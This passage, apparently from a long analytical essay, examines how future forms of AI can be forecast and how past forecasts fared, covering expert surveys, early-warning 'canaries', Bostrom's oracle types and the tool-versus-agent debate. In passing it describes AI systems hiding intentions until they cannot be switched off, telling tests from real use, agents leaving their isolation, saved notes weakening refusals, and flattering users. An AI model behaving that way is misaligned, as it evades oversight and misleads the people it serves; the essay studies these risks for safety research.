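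Scientist AI might be easier to adopt than a new technique. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that making AI honest requires changes to how developers train it. They could keep using neural networks and much of their present hardware, so Google DeepMind's argument that a new paradigm would start far behind applies less strongly. Scientist AI would not be a new paradigm under DeepMind's broad definition. Companies could also add it to the agents they already sell. But if every action needed approval from a second model as capable as the agent, the extra computation could be expensive, and a competitor could save money by leaving out the second model.

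Governments could remove that advantage by requiring guarantees, as they require safety certification for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Dalrymple and colleagues add that proofs could help rival countries reach agreements, because each side could check them without trusting the other. ARIA's loss of confidence in an international gatekeeper suggests that such an agreement won't come soon. Requirements for a single industry would be easier to introduce. For example, a water regulator could require a proof for every AI that controls a pump, even if no one has defined what counts as harm for a household assistant.

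## How future forms can be foreseen, and how well it has been done

ARIA planned part of its Safeguarded AI programme around specialised models, but general models improved so quickly that the plan became pointless. Any safety project that takes years relies on a forecast of what form AI will take, even if nobody has written it down. Researchers can make such forecasts by examining a safety method's assumptions, asking experts, watching for early signs, reasoning about extreme cases, or building a small version of a future system.

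### Asking what would break a safety method

A researcher can list what a safety method assumes and ask what kind of system would violate each assumption. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes this fairly easy, because it explains what each core assumption supports. For example, DeepMind assumes that AI abilities won't stop at the human level, so it plans to have AI systems help people with oversight. A system checked only by copies of itself would break this part of the plan, because the copies would share its faults.

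This method identifies possible future forms of AI, but not how likely each one is. A critic can imagine many systems that would defeat a monitor without knowing which anyone will build. The method also depends on people noticing an assumption and taking it seriously. The assumption that systems are trained and then deployed was on Gauthier's list in 2018, but Krakovna and Leike thought safety work would easily generalise beyond it.

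Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, suggest looking for hidden assumptions by imagining that history had gone differently in some respect an argument ignores, then asking whether the argument's conclusion would still hold. By this test, Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, seemed to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe.

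The same test applies to the claim that learning at scale beats other approaches. If video games had never created a mass market for graphics chips, which happen to suit neural networks, large networks might have remained too expensive to train, and another technique might have attracted the money. The claim therefore depends partly on which chips are cheap, so a forecaster should watch chip design as well as algorithms.

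### Asking experts

When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a report by 24 experienced researchers, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Of the 475 respondents, about a fifth were students, two thirds worked mainly in academia, 19 percent worked in corporate research, and just over half were in North America (AAAI, 2025).

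The 76 percent may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55 percent (about 260 people) answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31 percent (about 147) answered those on AI with a physical body. Three quarters of the second group considered a body important for the future of AI research, but people who doubted this had less reason to choose the topic.

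The question about scaling is also ambiguous. The report lists several weaknesses of the AI of early 2025, including poor long-term planning and no continual learning. Someone who expected AGI only after developers had fixed these could reasonably answer "unlikely", yet might still expect the current paradigm, as DeepMind broadly defines it, to last. The answers show that many researchers thought current AI lacked something, but not which form of AI would supply it.

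Another question was more specific about the form AI would take. About 62 percent of respondents estimated that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. This estimate is hard to score because there is no agreed way to measure what percentage of a mixed system is symbolic. AlphaProof, for example, combined a learned network with software that checks formal proofs.

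Discussion can bring out people's reasons, which a percentage doesn't show. The Computing Community Consortium's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) drew on roundtables with AI researchers, but it presents its authors' own ideas, so readers can't tell how many participants agreed with them.

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) recommends asking experts about what they know from their daily work. A machine learning researcher knows where her own methods fail, even if she has no special insight into the route to human-level AI. A psychologist can point out human abilities that machines seem to lack.

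### Watching for early signs

Cremer and Whittlestone use such answers to find early-warning signs, which they call canaries after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. Experts list milestones on the way to some event, then draw an arrow from milestone A to milestone B if progress on A allows progress on B. A milestone is a canary if many arrows lead out of it, or if it is a bottleneck on the way to something important.

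As a trial, they used interviews in which Cremer had asked 25 experts from several disciplines what prevented machine learning from reaching human-level ability. One canary they identified was flexible memory, the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge. They thought it would let systems learn continually and revise old interpretations when new information arrives. But they drew the arrows themselves, so the map shows their own hypotheses, not a consensus of the 25 experts.

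One can extend this part of the map to a form of AI and compare it with the research of 2025 and 2026:

| Step | What to look for | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible memory | A network that stores new knowledge without losing the old | Hope learned two languages in turn almost as well as separately, but was poor at finding specific items in a long text |
| Continual learning | A network that keeps learning from a stream of new material | SEAL learned from passages it read, but gradually lost earlier ones |
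| A system that learns after release | Products whose parameters change as customers use them | Mostly still research |
| Safety tests lapse | Behaviour that changes after the tests | Already happens in experiments with agents that save notes |

The last step began before the earlier ones were complete. Engineers gave agents a memory by saving notes outside the network, and those notes were enough to weaken refusals. A map of the abilities that a network needs can miss the possibility that ordinary software will supply one of them instead.

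To be useful, a canary must also leave time to react. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that one advance could unlock the next very quickly. A wrong map could distract people from more important developments, and a good one could speed up AI by showing developers what to work on. They would still rather monitor some false signs than miss a real one, so they suggest a low threshold for calling something a canary.

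Their method works better for narrow questions. To foresee how AI might manipulate elections, for example, they would interview people who run online influence campaigns about what holds them back. One likely answer in 2021 was that voters stopped chatting once they realised they were talking to a bot, so bots getting better at conversation would have been a warning sign. But somebody has to choose the event before drawing the map, so the method won't reveal a form of AI that nobody has thought of.

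### Reasoning about extreme cases

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2022 that AI systems change in kind as they grow, so the faults of current systems are an incomplete guide to those of later ones. He compared an engineering approach, which starts from existing systems, with a philosophical approach, which starts from very advanced ones. Most discussions of how AI might fail are based on current systems or on people. Steinhardt wanted to add thought experiments as a third basis, although he thought each of the three had weaknesses.

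Byrnes's planner, which behaves well until people can no longer switch it off, is a thought experiment of this kind. Someone who had studied only image classifiers would have had little reason to think of this failure. Language models have since become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which is one ability the imagined system would need. This makes the scenario more plausible, but it isn't evidence that the models have hidden goals.

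Thought experiments provide no dates or probabilities, and they usually take a form of AI for granted. Drexler objected that studies of superintelligence had typically imagined a rational, utility-maximising agent, a concept first developed as an idealised model of human decision makers. Conclusions about that agent can be correct and still not apply to a network of services. Steinhardt also thought people who favour the philosophical approach underrate data. He expected well-chosen experiments on current systems to teach researchers a lot about future ones.

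### Building a small version

Researchers can also build a small version of a future system and study it. The looped model Huginn, for example, appeared in 2025, a year before The Information's report on recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. Safety researchers could have used it to practise monitoring hidden loops before a leading company adopted them.

A small version shows what is possible, but companies may adopt something different. Huginn could run far more loops than the larger published models use, so anyone who had designed a monitor for it would have prepared for a more extreme system than those models.

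A small system may also lack the ability that makes a large one dangerous. If it can't plan a deception, a monitor that works on it hasn't been tested against a system that can. The method therefore relies on DeepMind's assumption that abilities grow without large jumps, so that each generation of models is a reasonable guide to the next. Researchers who design an experiment to produce a failure, as Hammond and colleagues did with the two drivers who blocked an ambulance, can show that the failure is possible but not how often it will happen.

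### The record on dates

In the best-known study of past AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala examined forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Their database contained 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which included a date. The predicted dates often differed by 50 years. They also reported that experts and non-experts made very similar predictions, which suggested that expertise did not help.

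That comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the mathematician I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

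Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who made them. Among AGI researchers, 54 percent of predictions put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 percent among other AI researchers, 47 percent among futurists and 13 percent among everyone else. The groups are small but seem to differ. AGI researchers may be more optimistic because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. These percentages don't show which group was more accurate.

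There are still good reasons to distrust the dates. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that they differ by a century or so, which means many must be wrong, although the set might still be informative. Armstrong and Sotala add that experts judge best when they quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades.

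Forecasts of form are separate from forecasts of timing, because someone can be right about the kind of system and wrong about the date. Armstrong and Sotala argue that people are fairly good at predicting the results of hard work and money, but much worse at predicting new ideas. Agents and networks of services, which engineers can assemble from known parts, should therefore be easier to foresee than brain-like AGI, which requires someone to work out a suitable set of innate drives.

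### Bostrom's four types

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described four types of advanced AI. He was comparing the types and their dangers, not predicting which would come first, so his list can't be scored as a forecast. We can still check how well it describes the systems of 2026, though he had far more capable machines in mind.

| Type | What it does | Closest system in 2026 |
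|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | A chatbot, although many chatbots can also search the web or run code |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | A programming agent with a single assignment |
| Sovereign | Pursues broad, long-term aims on its own | No close match; a drop-in worker with a permanent job would come closer |
| Tool | Works like ordinary software, without goals of its own | A route planner or translation program |

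The types describe uses of AI fairly well, but it is misleading to treat them as separate machines. A developer can turn an oracle into a genie by adding scaffolding, so a safety case for the oracle may soon no longer apply.

Bostrom's warnings about oracles are easier to check. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists four. Bostrom was right that people could misuse even a well-behaved oracle, as ChatGPT's users soon did. He also warned that an oracle might manipulate people into asking easier questions. Chatbots flatter their users, which is a related but different fault.

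His third warning, that an oracle might change the world to make its answers easier to predict, remains a thought experiment. The fourth was that an oracle's idea of "staying inside the box" might change as it learned more. OpenAI's agents left their intended isolation in July 2026, but this alone doesn't show that their concepts had changed, and the warning is too vague to determine what evidence would.

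Bostrom also thought that people could easily confine an oracle. The July incident weakens confidence in confinement generally, although the systems involved had tools and assignments that a pure oracle would lack.

### Tools or agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that researchers worried too much about agents. In 2012, he criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for neglecting the difference between agents and tools. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reposts this part of his critique, which uses Google Maps as an example of a tool. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it.

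Karnofsky described AI tools and AI agents as both working in two steps. Both first calculate which action would do best on some measure. A tool then explains the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could nearly always separate the steps and choose the tool version. He argued that a tool would have no reason to trick anyone, and that tools should be the default picture of AGI.

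The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that people would choose agents, partly because human approval is slow and accounts for more of the remaining delay as the software improves. Suppose the building firm's agent prepares a payment in 10 seconds and the owner takes 50 seconds to approve it. Making the agent infinitely fast would reduce the total from 60 seconds to 50, while removing the owner's approval would reduce it to 10.

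The person may eventually make the results worse as well. In advanced chess, people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns better if it can choose what to look at, how long to compute and which outside resources to use. An agent can always decline to act, so in principle it can do at least as well as a tool.

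Gwern was right about the demand for agents. AI companies now compete to sell them. They do so because users want them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence. Karnofsky's default picture was wrong for these products, although many people still use chatbots only for advice.

Karnofsky's two steps describe current AI systems better than his conclusion does. The language model proposes an action, and the scaffolding either shows it to a person or carries it out. He expected people to use this separation to turn agents into tools, but developers have mostly used it to turn tools into agents. The separation also applies only to the scaffolding. Google Maps ranks routes by distance and traffic, but nobody can fully read the criteria inside a language model. Training on human ratings can make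 a model's advice flattering, so even a model that never acts can mislead people without any plan to trick them.

The evidence is mixed on Gwern's argument about intelligence, that tools learn less well than agents. Reinforcement learning has improved models' mathematics and programming, and models now use more computation on harder problems, as one would expect if Gwern were right. But language models first gained their broad knowledge by predicting text that people had written, and Byrnes thought in 2025 that most of their abilities still came from imitation. Passive prediction has therefore taken AI further than one would expect from Gwern's argument.

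Part of the essay is too vague to score. It counts attention, the mechanism that lets a network weight some parts of its input more heavily than others, as a kind of action. By that standard, every transformer is already partly an agent, and it is hard to see what result could prove the claim wrong. Karnofsky's default picture is similarly hard to score because he gave neither a date nor a measure of how common tools would have to be.

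### Why remembered forecasts mislead

These forecasts are still well known because people found them important, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose 100 people predict the form of future AI and ten are right. If later writers cite eight of the correct forecasts and nine of the 90 wrong ones, their readers will see a success rate of 47 percent, although the true rate is 10 percent.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh studied five famous AI predictions, including those of the Dartmouth conference that launched the field in 1956. They concluded that experts tend to be overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement. But a prediction may be famous because it failed spectacularly, so five famous cases can't show how often forecasters are right.

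Later revisions can also lead readers to give a forecast too much credit. Gwern's essay dates from 2016, but the current version discusses GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Gwern adds that the danger of a tool planning like an agent had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 proved so good at imitating agents. It is useful to know what changed his mind, but this passage was not part of the 2016 forecast.

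A forecast is easier to score if it includes a date and a clear condition for failure. For example, someone could predict that by the end of 2028, at least one of the five largest AI companies will sell a system whose parameters change while a customer uses it. If researchers published many such forecasts and kept the failed ones on record, they could find out which forecasting methods work. Cremer and Whittlestone want people to test their proposed method this way, by tracking its predictions as AI research advances.

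### Useful work from a wrong forecast

Safety work can be useful even if it started from the wrong picture of future AI. In 2016, Christiano thought developers would most likely train prosaic AGI by reinforcement learning. The following year, he, Leike and colleagues tested a way to train reinforcement learning agents on human feedback. People watched pairs of short clips of simulated robots or Atari games and chose the better one. A second network learned to predict their choices and supplied the agent's reward.

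The systems that became dominant learned mainly by predicting text. But the method needed only a person who could choose between two pieces of behaviour, so developers could replace the clips with a chatbot's written answers.

This is one of the best-known successes of safety research, so it is a biased example too. ARIA's programme, which lost its specialised AI but kept its tools for modelling and proof, is probably more typical.
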